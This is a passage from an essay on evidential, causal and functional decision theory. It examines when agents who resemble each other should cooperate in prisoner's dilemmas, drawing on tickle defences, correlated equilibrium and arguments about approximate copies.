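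Ahmed's version of the defence has two premises. The first is that the unwelcome condition leads to the act only through the agent's current desires and beliefs. The second is that she knows enough about those desires and beliefs that her act gives her no further evidence of the condition. The defence fails if either premise is false. The first would be false if the lesion changed how Susan reasons without changing what she wants or believes, and the second would be false if she had a relevant desire that she could not detect.

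The philosopher Ellery Eells had earlier argued that a sophisticated agent does not need a distinctive sensation. As Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains, Eells replaced the tickle with a "metatickle", a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires. He assumed that a common cause makes a rational person act by giving her beliefs and desires in light of which that act is best. If she knows what those beliefs and desires are, she already has all the information about the common cause that her act could give her. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* gives the condition in Eells's notation, where R describes the agent's beliefs and desires, A is an act, and CC is the state that the act seemed to indicate:

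Pr(CC | A & R) = Pr(CC | not-A & R)

The trusting and wary players fit this pattern. Alice's knowledge that she is trusting takes the place of R, and her probability that Bob will cooperate is 0.9 on both sides of the equation. An agent should still be careful about applying such statistics to herself. EDT agents who know their own beliefs would defect whether they were trusting or wary, so players who cooperate 90% of the time when trusting must be choosing in some other way, and their record may be a poor guide to what another EDT agent will do.

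In the model with both procedures, Alice's knowledge that she holds b₁ has the same effect on any correlation that runs only through E. Given b₁, the probability that Bob holds the same beliefs is π whether she cooperates or defects. But R describes her beliefs and desires, which are the inputs to D, and she does not yet know the output. Someone can know that she is about to multiply 317 by 48 without knowing that the answer is 15,216. When Alice learns what D returns on b₁, she also learns what Bob does if he is running D on b₁. This part of the correlation remains, and its size is ρπ. E affects how likely Bob is to give D the same input, but it adds no correlation of its own.

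Ahmed accepts that some correlations survive in this way. He argues that the tickle defence removes the supposed conflict between EDT and CDT in medical cases like Susan's, but treats the prisoner's dilemma as a realistic case in which they do conflict. Two prisoners may be alike in how they reason or how they carry out their decisions, as well as in their initial inclinations.

*Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) distinguishes common causes from predictions in another way. It treats a gene that influences a choice as equivalent to a predictor who makes her predictions come true by interfering with the agent's decision. It argues that causal and evidential theories, properly qualified, disagree only when the predictor genuinely predicts the decision. If Bob runs Alice's D on her beliefs, he is much more like a genuine predictor than like a gene, because what he does depends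 on the answer her own reasoning will produce.

If only correlations through D survive, EDT starts to look like FDT. The forum post *Is EDT correct?* asks whether any real difference remains between EDT and a version of CDT that allows for logical dependence, and reports trouble constructing a case that separates them. The termite letter seems to be such a case. The homeowner may know all her beliefs and desires but not yet have worked out whether she will pay. Until she does, her act remains evidence about the termites, and EDT and FDT still disagree.

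### Can self-knowledge remove the rest?

Eells and Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of EDT, hoped for a more complete reconciliation with CDT. Jeffrey held that the beliefs and desires that matter are those the agent has at the end of deliberation. He argued that a prisoner who knows his own decision by then knows almost as much about the other prisoner's choice as he will after acting. If so, Δ is close to 0 at the end of deliberation, and an EDT agent defects even against a very similar player.

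Brian Skyrms modeled deliberation as a gradual process and showed that an agent may never reach that point. In his model, which Huttegger reconstructs, an agent becomes more confident that she will perform whichever act currently looks better. The correlation between her act and the state shrinks continuously to zero as she approaches certainty about either act.

In the standard game, let x be Alice's probability that she will defect, and suppose for illustration that Δ is 4x(1 − x). Δ is then 1 when she is undecided and 0 when she is certain. Cooperating looks better when Δ is above one half, which happens when x is between about 0.15 and 0.85. If Alice starts out undecided, she leans more and more toward cooperating until x reaches about 0.15. If x fell any further, defecting would look better and x would rise again. She therefore stays about 85% confident that she will cooperate. She becomes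 certain to defect only if x starts above about 0.85. CDT forbids cooperating altogether, so the two theories still disagree.

Huttegger fixes this by letting the correlation disappear whether or not the agent is close to certainty. In his model, the two conditional probabilities move toward each other throughout deliberation and stay equal once they meet. An agent facing Newcomb's problem may lean toward taking one box at first, but she ends up certain to take both, as CDT recommends. He accepts that the theories still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective at doing what she decides.

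Neither model fits exact twins well. As long as Alice gives both acts some probability and is sure that Bob will match her, p is 1 and q is 0, however much she has learned about her beliefs and desires. The two probabilities cannot get closer unless she starts to doubt the match. She can find out what D returns, but by then she has an answer, and EDT may have used the correlation to produce it. The models are more plausible for agents who resemble each other in inclinations that they gradually discover in themselves.

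If the correlation disappears, EDT agrees with CDT in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is better whatever the other player does. But Sobel (1986) argues in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* that in games without a dominant act, the agent can lose the correlation and still end up with the wrong belief.

In Sobel's example, a moviegoer wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also thinks that the theater flashes a subliminal message when, and only when, it has popcorn, and that he will go to the lobby if and only if the message influences him. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn, so EDT favors going. As he becomes more confident that he will go, he becomes more confident that there is popcorn. By the end, going may give him no further evidence, but only because he has already convinced himself that there is popcorn, even though he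 should have stayed in his seat on his original evidence.

A correlation can also arise after D has finished, when the agents carry out their decisions. The formula act = D(b, u) leaves this out because it assumes that agents do what they decide to do. Jeffrey proposed judging each act on the supposition that one has finally decided on it. If Alice has decided to defect and only an accident peculiar to her could prevent it, she would learn nothing about Bob from the accident. Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which whatever stops one prisoner from carrying out a decision is likely to stop the other too. Even if Alice knows her own decision, she then has to treat what she actually does as evidence about what Bob does.

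Sobel accepts that the case is possible but doubts it is realistic. A stroke or a secret dose of sodium pentothal could keep a prisoner from doing what she had decided to do, but would be unlikely to affect both prisoners at once. (Changing her mind does not count, because the supposition concerns her final decision.) So for most people, similar failures of execution will add little to Δ. They could add more for agents whose bodies or machinery tend to fail in the same circumstances.

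### The dispute over everyday cases

Few people will ever play against a copy of themselves, but Soares argues in *Newcomblike problems are the norm* that people face similar problems all the time. They judge each other at first sight and read facial expressions that are mostly beyond the other person's control. In his view, a situation is Newcomblike whenever information about what someone will decide leaks out and others act on it. The information can be imperfect, as long as the person would have leaked something different if they had been going to act differently.

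Soares describes two acquaintances who cannot hold down jobs and blame bad luck. Each time they act unreliably, they believe they are taking the best available action, but neither can act unreliably and still appear reliable. He compares them to a CDT agent playing against a copy made from the same template. The agent reasons about what agents made from the template will do but overlooks that it is one of them.

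In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni replies that most of these cases stop being Newcomblike once the agent accounts for what she already knows about herself. DiGiovanni also uses "Newcomblike" more narrowly than Soares, excluding cases in which the non-causal dependence is too weak to affect what anyone should do.

For example, untrustworthy people may be more likely both to cheat and to have expressions that put others on guard. But someone deciding whether to cheat already knows something about how trustworthy she is and how she is thinking about her own expressions. Given this knowledge, cheating may not be further evidence of how others see her. DiGiovanni adds that seriously considering an antisocial act seems to cause the revealing expression. If so, someone following CDT can already count the expression as a downside of considering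 the act.

Some evidence from psychology supports this. Slepian and Ames (2016), in *Internalized Impressions*, report that people's expectations of how others will judge them mediate the link between how trustworthy their faces look and how deceptively they behave. Such an expectation is a belief, so it belongs to b. People who expect others to distrust them can screen off the part of the correlation that runs through this belief, but only if they know they have it.

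Poker, another of Soares's examples, is harder to classify. DiGiovanni regards a poker face as a way of causing opponents to form useful beliefs. A reader objected that a player who tries to look as though she will not fold differs from one who really will not fold. DiGiovanni answered that being a certain kind of person is a habit that people build over time, and that this habit causes others to react to them. The reader replied that trying to build a habit is different from having it. The reader's point seems right, but it does not show that folding is further evidence about a player's face once she knows how her face feels and what she has been thinking.

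Soares's most detailed example is a job interview. The interviewer reacts to the candidate's demeanor, and the candidate then acts boldly or timidly:

| | Acts boldly | Acts timidly |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident demeanor** | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **Shy demeanor** | −$10 | $0 |

In the bottom left cell, the interviewer laughs at the candidate. A candidate who knows that he will be timid looks shy, and one who knows that he will be bold looks confident. In the room, acting timidly is never worse than acting boldly and may be better, so a CDT candidate who assigns any probability to looking shy acts timidly. If he foresees this, he looks shy from the start and does not get the job.

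Both writers think the candidate should resolve beforehand to be bold. Soares says keeping the resolution means using something other than causal reasoning in the interview. DiGiovanni says a real commitment removes the timid option, so the candidate doesn't need to depart from CDT. On this account, the resolution helps by causing a confident demeanor. A candidate who has made no resolution and finds himself acting shyly cannot undo the effect by suddenly acting boldly.

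This explains why resolving in advance works. It is less clear whether the tickle defence settles what an EDT candidate should do if he arrives without a resolution. Let p be the probability that he looks confident if he acts boldly, and q the probability that he looks confident if he acts timidly. Acting boldly is worth 100,000p − 10(1 − p), and acting timidly is worth 100,000q, so boldness is better if p exceeds q by as little as 0.0001. DiGiovanni claims only that people probably have enough insight into the causes of their decisions to remove any dependence that would affect the choice. In the standard game, that means reducing Δ to one half or less. Here it means eliminating almost all of the dependence, and few people know their own demeanor that precisely.

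Whether the candidate's position resembles a game against a twin depends on what produced his demeanor. Suppose he half-consciously worked out on the way to the interview how he would behave, and his face shows the result. His earlier self then ran D on nearly the same beliefs he has now, as a twin would. If he remembers the conclusion, he already knows what his face has been showing and learns nothing new about it from his act. If he does not remember, his act is evidence of that conclusion, and Soares's comparison with the copy is a good one. If instead his face shows only general nervousness, which he can feel, DiGiovanni's reply is more convincing.

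Soares also recalls that, when he worked at Google, he sometimes needed several team leads to approve a project, and he pitched it to each one differently, according to his model of how that person made decisions. His model concerned D, so a team lead who knew her own beliefs and desires would still not know everything in it. But she has heard the pitch by the time she decides, so she learns nothing more from her decision about which pitch she got. An EDT agent can therefore ignore how Soares chose the pitch, but an FDT agent may still care, because the pitch depended on how she would respond, as the contents of the boxes do in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

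Soares concedes that many such situations do not feel like decisions, and that in many others the leaked information barely affects the payoffs. He also thinks that people usually handle the rest well, because they care about honor, fairness and their reputations. The remaining dispute is over how much an act still reveals after the agent has taken stock of her beliefs and feelings, which neither writer measures.

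## Whether agents must form beliefs alike or only hold the same beliefs

An agent can examine her beliefs without knowing how she formed them, and she will usually know even less about how the other player formed his. Buhler's conditions for cooperation nevertheless require the players' belief-forming procedures to be linked. Caspar Oesterheld, who writes on decision theory and had given Buhler feedback on the post, objected to this requirement.

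### Oesterheld's objection

Oesterheld imagines that Alice and Bob use completely different belief-forming procedures on completely different evidence and happen to end up in the same belief state:

E₁(x₁) = E₂(x₂) = b

Both agents have the same beliefs b and use the same decision procedure D, so if they also have the same utilities u, each performs D(b, u). Part of b is the belief that they share their beliefs and D. If D is EDT or FDT, both will cooperate, and Oesterheld thinks they should. How they arrived at b seems to make no difference. He therefore asks why anyone needs to discuss epistemic algorithms, when decision theorists and game theorists normally discuss only the beliefs people happen to have.

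For example, Alice might study the record of 100 games between twins and conclude that p is 0.9 and q is 0.1. Bob might never see the record, but reach the same two figures after talking to a psychologist who has interviewed them both. An EDT agent with these figures cooperates, wherever they came from. (Having "the same beliefs" here means having mirror-image beliefs, so that Bob believes about Alice whatever she believes about him.)

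Buhler replied with the example of CooperateBot, a player that cooperates no matter what. If Alice believes that her decision is linked to CooperateBot's, then given that belief she should cooperate. But the belief is false, because CooperateBot would cooperate even if she defected. By defecting, she would get 3 instead of 2. Buhler says that two agents cannot make their decisions depend on each other just by believing that they do.

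This is true, but CooperateBot is not a counterexample to Oesterheld's claim. Oesterheld stipulated that Bob runs Alice's D on Alice's beliefs, and CooperateBot doesn't run D at all. Alice's beliefs about Bob are correct in Oesterheld's example, and Buhler's example shows only that she could hold the same beliefs and be wrong.

In the standard game, if Bob's move is independent of Alice's, she loses exactly 1 by cooperating, whatever he does. If the two moves are completely linked, she loses exactly 1 by defecting, because both players then get 1 instead of 2. Since both mistakes lose her the same amount, an EDT agent cooperates only if she thinks the link is more likely than not.

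Buhler also argued that two players who both believe they should cooperate would not necessarily both defect if one of them instead believed he should defect. According to Buhler, whether they would depends on how they came to believe that their decisions were linked.

Here it matters which part of Alice's reasoning we imagine changing. If she concludes "I should defect" because D returns "defect" on b, then Bob defects too, because he also runs D on b, even though his E differs from hers. If instead Alice's evidence had given her different beliefs, Bob's beliefs would stay the same unless his evidence and his E were connected to hers. The belief-forming procedures therefore matter if we ask what would have happened had Alice believed something else. But by the time she chooses, she already has b and is comparing the acts that D might return on it.

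Buhler's argument would be stronger if Alice could change her own beliefs while choosing. Oesterheld agrees that one has to assume she does not change them in a way that leads her to defect without making Bob much more likely to defect. He regards this as an assumption about how the agents decide, since a belief-forming procedure in the usual sense would not make such changes.

By the end of the exchange, Buhler thought that he and Oesterheld mostly agreed but were using incompatible definitions. He still worried that Oesterheld's simpler framing leads people to underestimate how fragile these links are. It is easy to argue that very different agents will converge on the same decision theory, but harder if the theory must also guarantee that they won't tamper with their beliefs. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, Buhler argues that people do not seem to meet the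 conditions under which evidential cooperation with distant agents should change their altruistic priorities, though he adds that he probably states his views there more strongly than he holds them.

### How Alice could know that Bob shares her beliefs

Oesterheld assumes that Alice believes Bob's beliefs match hers. A real player would need some reason to believe this, such as a shared E. In the earlier model, a shared E affected Δ only by raising π, the probability that Bob holds Alice's beliefs given that she holds them. Anything else that raised π by the same amount would have the same effect on Δ.

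Suppose Alice follows EDT and is certain that Bob runs her D. People in her position end up in one of four equally common belief states, and Bob's act is independent of hers unless he is in the same state. If she knows nothing about how he forms beliefs, the probability that he is in her state is 1/4, so Δ is also 1/4 and she defects. If she learns that he has her E and has seen the same evidence, Δ rises to 1 and she cooperates.

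Now suppose she learns nothing about Bob's E, but a referee examines both players' beliefs and announces that they match. The referee is right 90% of the time, whether or not the beliefs do match. The probability of a match is now

(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.75,

so Alice again has enough reason to cooperate, provided that the announcement itself does not drive the players' beliefs apart.

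The referee's announcement is new evidence, and the players may respond to it differently. If Alice trusts the referee and Bob does not, their beliefs will differ once they have both heard the announcement, and Bob may defect. So the referee can replace a shared E only if the players respond to the referee in much the same way, though their procedures can differ in every other respect. Players with different procedures can also reach the same belief when the evidence is so plain that any competent reasoner would draw the same conclusion from it, as when both read the same table of payoffs.

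Oesterheld's argument therefore shows that once Alice has b, E makes no difference to what she should do, or to whether Bob will do the same once he also has b. Buhler's replies show that Alice can have b even when it is false, and that whether she should trust it depends partly on how the two players formed their beliefs. The replies do not show that the procedures must be linked. Oesterheld had already granted most of the practical point, since he accepts that players will typically need similar procedures and similar evidence to arrive at the right b.

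### Beliefs as the starting point of game theory

Oesterheld is right that game theorists usually start from beliefs. For example, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) prove a theorem in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* that describes each player by a *type*, which consists of an action, a payoff function and a set of probabilities for the other player's types. Because the other player's types include probabilities of their own, a single type determines what a player believes about the other's action, the other's beliefs, the other's beliefs about her beliefs, and so on. This also shows that Oesterheld's b, which includes a belief about b itself, is coherent, since Alice can be certain that Bob's type mirrors hers.

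This framework includes neither the belief-forming procedure E nor the action-selecting procedure D. Each type's probabilities are given, so E isn't needed to produce them. D is absent because Aumann and Brandenburger say of a player "simply that he does a, and believes b," not that he acts as he does because of what he believes. They then ask which combinations of actions and beliefs meet certain standards.

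A player's *conjecture* is the set of probabilities she assigns to the other player's actions. She is *rational* if her action maximizes her expected payoff given that conjecture, and she *knows* something if she gives it probability 1. Under the two-player theorem, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the two payoff functions, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures. That is, if we treat each player's conjecture as the other player's randomized strategy, neither player can raise her expected payoff by changing only her own strategy.

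To prove this, suppose Bob gives positive probability to some action of Alice's. He knows that she is rational, and he knows her payoffs and her conjecture about what he will do, so the action must be a best reply to that conjecture. The same reasoning applies to every action of Bob's that Alice thinks possible. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best replies to the other, so the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Neither player needs to know that the other knows any of this.

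In the standard game, Bob can give positive probability to Alice's cooperating only if cooperating is one of her best replies. It isn't, because defecting gives her 1 more whatever she believes he will do. So Bob must be certain that Alice will defect, and she must be certain that he will too.

Defecting always has the higher expected payoff because the definition of rationality requires Alice to evaluate her act and every alternative using the same conjecture, which is a single set of probabilities. In effect, p equals q and Δ is 0 for every player the theorem covers.

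Suppose Alice and Bob are exact twins, each with two possible types. The cooperating type is certain that the other player cooperates, and the defecting type is certain that the other player defects. An outsider who assigns probability 1/2 each to mutual cooperation and mutual defection will see a perfect correlation between the players' choices. But the cooperating Alice is not rational by Aumann and Brandenburger's definition, because she gets 2 and would get 3 by defecting with the same conjecture about Bob. The defecting Alice is rational, because she gets 1 and would get 0 by cooperating. An EDT agent who doesn't yet know which type she is would compare the 2 that cooperators get with the 1 that defectors get, but the definition rules out this comparison.

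Aumann and Brandenburger come close to treating a player's action as evidence about the other player's when they discuss free choice. They include a player's own action in their description of the state of the world, and say that the player remains free to act otherwise, "but then the state is different." If the state is different, Bob's action might be different too. However, they assume that each player knows her own action, because they think of actions as conscious choices. She then learns nothing new about Bob from her act, and must judge the alternatives by her actual conjecture about what he will do. Their theorem therefore gives Oesterheld a precedent for ignoring where beliefs come from, but it does not support his conclusion that the players should cooperate.

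The theorem does require each player to know the other's conjecture, and Aumann and Brandenburger give an example of how this could happen. Someone buying a car may know that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and what those statistics are. She then knows what he expects her to do. Aumann and Brandenburger do not want to make too much of this example, but it is a useful comparison for Alice. The buyer can infer the salesman's beliefs from his evidence only if she also knows roughly what he concludes from such evidence. She needs to know his E, but she does not have to reason the same way herself. If Alice and Bob share an E, Alice can learn Bob's by examining her own.

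### The common prior

The nearest thing to a shared belief-forming procedure in standard game theory is the *common prior* assumption, that players would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, adopts it and attributes differences between people's probabilities to differences in what they have learned or experienced. In the paper's abstract, "information" may even include upbringing and genetic makeup. If we read the term that broadly, almost any difference between two people's belief-forming procedures could count as a difference in their information, and the assumption would barely constrain how alike the procedures are.

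Aumann and Brandenburger's result does not require a common prior for two players. For three or more, it requires both a common prior and common knowledge of the players' conjectures. They illustrate this with a game in which Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails. Rowena wins if the coins match, and Colin wins if they differ. At the same time, a third player, Matt, chooses between West, which gives him 3 if the coins match and 0 otherwise, and East, which always gives him 2. Rowena and Colin each think the other is equally likely to show either side. Matt also thinks each coin is equally likely to show either side, but he believes there is a 3/4 chance that they will match. He therefore chooses West, which has an expected payoff of 2.25.

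All three players are rational, and their conjectures are common knowledge. They also agree about what each player will probably do, but these beliefs do not form a Nash equilibrium. If the coins were independent, as they are in an equilibrium, West would be worth only 1.5 and Matt would choose East. Matt believes that the other two players' choices are correlated, and he can keep believing this because he started from a different prior, which a common prior assumption would have ruled out. So even in standard game theory, how players form their beliefs can matter, particularly their beliefs about how other people's choices are correlated.

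### Correlation through signals

Choices can also be correlated when the players' action-selecting procedures are unrelated. In Aumann's account, chance picks a pair of actions, one for each player, with probabilities that both players know. Each player is then privately recommended their own action. The probabilities form a *correlated equilibrium* if neither player can gain by disobeying a recommendation while the other obeys.

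A recommendation is part of a player's evidence, x. It affects the player's beliefs, b, and the player then uses an action-selecting procedure, D, to choose an action based on b. Alice can learn something about Bob's recommendation from her own because a single random draw determined both. The players need not have the same D, so Alice could follow CDT while Bob follows EDT.

Aumann's example is the game of Chicken, in which each player wants to dare while the other yields, but both do worst if both dare:

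| | Bob yields | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Alice dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without recommendations, the game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player dares and gets 7, while the other yields and gets 2. In the third, each player yields with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 4⅔.

Now let chance pick "both yield", "only Alice dares" and "only Bob dares" with probability 1/3 each, and never pick "both dare". If Alice's recommendation is to dare, she knows that Bob's is to yield. Obeying gives her 7 and disobeying 6. If her recommendation is to yield, Bob is equally likely to have received either recommendation. Then

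V(yield) = ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4

V(dare) = ½ × 7 + ½ × 0 = 3.5

So she obeys in both cases, and Bob does too because the game is symmetric. Each player expects (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5, more than they would expect in the equilibrium where both randomize independently.

An outsider who watched many such games would find a strong negative correlation between the players' acts. When Alice yields, Bob yields half the time, and when she dares, he always yields. But once Alice has read her recommendation, her own act gives her no further evidence about Bob's. If she is told to yield, Bob will yield with probability one half whether she obeys or not. EDT and CDT therefore agree that she should obey, provided that nothing else links the players. She might notice that players who dared had earned 7 on average and players who yielded only 4, but deciding to dare every time on that basis would be a mistake. Against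 an obedient Bob, who yields in two games out of three, she would average only 4⅔.

Forges and Ray (2024), in *"Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies": Back to the roots*, review the 1974 paper in which Aumann introduced the idea. His example there was a larger game with the same payoff of 5 each, and no one recommended actions to the players. A device picked A, B or C with equal probability. One player learned only whether it had picked A, and the other only whether it had picked C. Each could then work out that they should dare if the device had picked their letter and yield otherwise. This version requires more of the players' belief-forming procedures, because a player who learns "not A" has to conclude that B and C are equally likely and expect the other player to reason correctly from a different clue. The players can do this with different procedures, as long as both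 interpret the device correctly.

Forges and Ray also review recent laboratory experiments in which a mediator gives people recommendations. The vast majority follow them, but it is hard to tell which of several possible reasons they have.

No such signal can produce cooperation in the standard game, because no correlated equilibrium of that game includes a recommendation to cooperate. Suppose Alice is advised to cooperate and Bob will follow his own recommendation. His move doesn't depend on whether she follows hers, so she gains 1 by defecting, whatever she can infer about his recommendation from her own. Even if both players always receive the same recommendation, she gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating.

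Aumann makes the same point with a version of the dilemma in which a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator gets 0. As in the standard game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the players could let a coin decide which of them defected alone, each would average 3, which is more than they get from mutual cooperation. But the player chosen to cooperate would get 1 by defecting and 0 by obeying, so the arrangement collapses.

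Making the players decide before they heard their recommendations would not help. Forges and Ray describe a weaker kind of equilibrium in which each player chooses in advance whether to let the device move for them. In one of their games, this raises each player's expected payoff from 3 to 4. In the standard game, however, Alice would do better to keep control of her move and defect, because she would gain 1 every time the device would have made her cooperate.

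Aumann proves more generally that if the players have a common prior and each always maximizes expected payoff given their information, then an outsider's probabilities for their actions form a correlated equilibrium. So in the standard game, players who meet these conditions always defect, however similar they are. As in his later work with Brandenburger, the result depends on how he compares acts. When player 1 considers disobeying, Aumann writes, "the payoffs change, but 1's information remains the same."

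An EDT agent might still cooperate because of something she learned, but not because of a recommendation. A recommendation can change how likely Alice thinks Bob is to cooperate, but it changes p and q by the same amount and so leaves Δ unchanged. If she found out that Bob was running her D on her beliefs, she would learn that his act depends on the same calculation as hers. This would raise Δ, and she would cooperate if it rose above one half.

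## Exact copies, approximate copies and agents with different goals

Bob will rarely run exactly Alice's D, even if both learned the same theory. For an EDT agent, a slightly weaker resemblance lowers Δ only slightly. FDT has no built-in way to handle degrees of resemblance. An FDT agent sets the output of one particular function, and Bob's act changes only if it depends on that function.

Soares and Levinstein think an approximate match is enough. Their FDT agent cooperates because her twin runs "(a close approximation of) my algorithm", and they hold that an agent's outputs should still vary with those of a decent but imperfect approximation of her. They don't require the other party to run an algorithm at all. Death might look up the agent's location in an appointment book, and they say that if the book is reliable, its entries depend on the output of her algorithm.

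But a reliable match is not always enough for FDT agents. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor looks only at eye color. A blue-eyed FDT agent then takes both boxes, because the prediction doesn't depend on her decision. FDT therefore needs a way to distinguish an approximate copy from something that is merely correlated with the agent's choice, and an approximate copy's choice might match hers less often than a prediction based on her eye color does.

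### The approximation argument

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, a LessWrong post from September 2022, argues that a close approximation does not suffice. It distinguishes two versions of theories such as UDT and FDT. An agent who follows the causal version sets the output of her decision procedure with a *do*, as in the FDT formula. An agent who follows the conditional version asks what she would expect if she learned that her procedure returned that output. The argument runs as follows:

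1. Real agents cannot carry out the ideal theory exactly. With limited time and memory, they sample some possibilities instead of considering all of them, or use rules of thumb.
2. Two agents will probably approximate the theory in different ways.
3. A decision procedure amounts to a large table that pairs each situation with an act. Two different approximations are two different tables, so they need separate nodes in a graph of what logically depends on what. Both nodes lie downstream of the ideal theory, because each agent is trying to do what the ideal recommends.
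4. Setting a node changes only what lies downstream of it. If Alice sets her own output, the ideal theory stays as it was, and so does Bob's output.
5. In the causal version, the probability that Bob cooperates is therefore the same whatever Alice does. Defecting is worth 1 more, so she defects.
6. In the conditional version, Alice's output is evidence about what the ideal recommends, and so about what Bob will do. If this evidence is strong enough, she cooperates.

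The post gives no figures, but a simple model shows how good the approximations have to be. Suppose each player does what the ideal recommends with probability *a* and otherwise does the opposite, and that their errors are independent. Alice has not yet worked out what the ideal recommends and gives each act an even chance. Then

p = a² + (1 − a)²

q = 2a(1 − a)

Δ = p − q = (2a − 1)².

Alice cooperates in the standard game if *a* is above about 0.85. For example, Δ is 0.64 when *a* is 0.9, so she cooperates, but 0.36 when *a* is 0.8, so she defects. If Bob's accuracy is *b* instead of *a*, Δ is (2a − 1)(2b − 1), so a player who is right 95% of the time should defect against one who is right 75% of the time. In the version with a million dollars at stake, where the threshold was 0.001, two players who are right 52% of the time could cooperate.

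These results assume that Alice doesn't know what the ideal recommends. If she is 90% confident that it recommends cooperating, and *a* is 0.9, Δ drops to about 0.39. If she is certain, Δ is 0, because her act is then evidence only of whether she has made a mistake, and her mistakes are independent of Bob's. The post says that the correlation must not be screened off, but it also gives readers a reason to think that the ideal conditional theory recommends cooperation. A reader who is convinced has lost some of the uncertainty that the correlation depends on.

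A defender of the causal version could reply that the two players might, by luck, be using the same approximation. Alice would then control Bob's output with some probability e. According to the post, e will be too low, because a theory can be approximated in very many ways and even a very small difference breaks the link. This is convincing in the standard game, where e would have to exceed one half, but less convincing in games where one in a thousand would be enough.

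The post compares the causal version with an odd form of CDT in which an agent counts every physically identical body as herself. Two such agents would cooperate in identical rooms but defect if the walls of their rooms differed in color. According to the post, a shared algorithm is a somewhat sturdier link than physical identity because it leaves out most physical detail, but both links are fragile in the same way.

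### Partial agreement with the ideal

The post considers an objection from Oesterheld that bounded agents may still follow the ideal theory exactly in easy cases, of which the prisoner's dilemma is one of the easiest. If we split the ideal theory's table into a part for simple situations and a part for the rest, two players might both implement the simple part perfectly. They would then share a node for that part, and setting it would affect both players' actions.

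The post replies that the players must split the table in exactly the same place. If Alice's simple part contains one situation that Bob's lacks, they are again implementing different tables. They would also need to be confident that their splits matched, but a player with more computing power would probably follow the ideal in more situations. The post adds that real decisions are so messy that hardly anyone follows the ideal in them with near certainty.

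Giving every situation its own node would avoid the problem of matching splits. According to the post, agents are unlikely to know the full range of situations in enough detail for this, especially if situations vary continuously. But it isn't obvious that they need to, because the FDT formula sets what the function returns on one set of inputs. Two players who both compute the ideal's answer to the game they are playing share that answer, whatever they would do in other situations. The post's objection is stronger when the game is too hard for either player to solve exactly.

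Agents could also converge on one way of approximating the theory because it stands out (a *Schelling point*), just as two people who lose each other in a city may both go to the main station. This would raise the correlation and so help the conditional version. To help the causal version, the convergence would have to be exact, and a player with more computing power would have to give up accuracy to match a weaker one.

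Alice could instead use the fact that Bob's approximation depends on the ideal. She would then choose as if she were setting the ideal's output, and count Bob's act as partly under her control. In the post's example, Bob reasons this way too. Alice imagines that she is the ideal reasoner and that Bob is an approximator who imagines the same about himself. She expects him to think that two ideal reasoners are playing, and therefore to cooperate. Since she takes him to be only an approximator, she concludes that she can defect without changing his choice. Bob reasons likewise, and both defect.

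The conditional version also has problems. Some agents may start from a few basic principles and develop toward an ideal theory as they learn, instead of starting from the ideal theory and approximating it. Their choices could be much less correlated, since small initial differences might grow. An agent with little time may also fail to notice a correlation. The post therefore claims only that the conditional version is preferable, other things being equal, for someone who wants robust cooperation with similar opponents. It accepts that each version is correct by its own standard.

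### Who decides what counts as a node

A commenter objected that the post takes the rules for logical nodes too seriously. On this view, logical nodes are practical constructions that we add to a causal model to help predict what follows from a decision, and agents who care about different things may draw them differently. Alice can therefore draw one node for the reasoning she and Bob share and treat their differences as noise.

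This would restore cooperation, but Alice then needs a standard for which nodes to draw. If the standard is whether a node helps predict when two acts will match, eye color could qualify as a node, and FDT's reason for ignoring it would no longer hold. Any other standard still has to be specified.

The same difficulty came up in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy. Abram Demski said that nearly everyone who has thought hard about the subject agrees that you control the policy of agents who "sufficiently resemble you". Nick Beckstead asked how to estimate this, for example when working out how many extra votes your own vote brings a candidate. Demski said the EDT answer is to ask how strongly the decisions correlate. He would then adjust that answer by asking how much the correlation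 changes if you forget some of what you know, and he noted that it usually rises a lot.

A reader of the exchange agreed that no objective fact links one person's decision to another's, and that everything depends on how one models the other people. The reader gave an example with ten voters. Either each has a 40% chance of voting for a certain candidate, or each has a 60% chance, and the two hypotheses are equally likely. If Alice votes for the candidate, the probability of the 60% hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and each other voter then supports the candidate with probability 0.52. If she votes the other way, that probability is 0.48. Across the nine other voters, the difference adds up to 0.36 votes, so an EDT agent would value her vote at 1.36 votes. A Δ of 0.04 is far too small to matter in the standard game, but calculating it requires no judgment about whether two algorithms are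 alike.

Johannes Treutlein has pointed out why the two approaches differ. Correlations change smoothly as we vary our probabilities, but two fully specified algorithms in fully specified situations are either logically identical or not. He thinks it possible that, on the strict reading, humans never correlate with anything.

FDT's supporters need not accept the strict reading. In the exchange, Rob Bensinger said that the FDT paper was meant to leave open whether agents use counterfactuals or conditional probabilities, and that it used the causal formula partly because this was easier to explain to philosophers. The approximation argument does not apply to a version of FDT that uses conditional probabilities, but supporters of that version have to explain how it differs from EDT.

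### Whether changing one algorithm changes a similar one

Suppose the other player is your brother, an almost exact copy of you, or the next version of the same language model. To tell whether a change in your algorithm's output would change theirs, we need a logical counterfactual that covers more than one function. We have to suppose that your function returned something else, and then say what other functions would return. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) that there is no fact about what those other functions would return, and that FDT therefore gives no verdict even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

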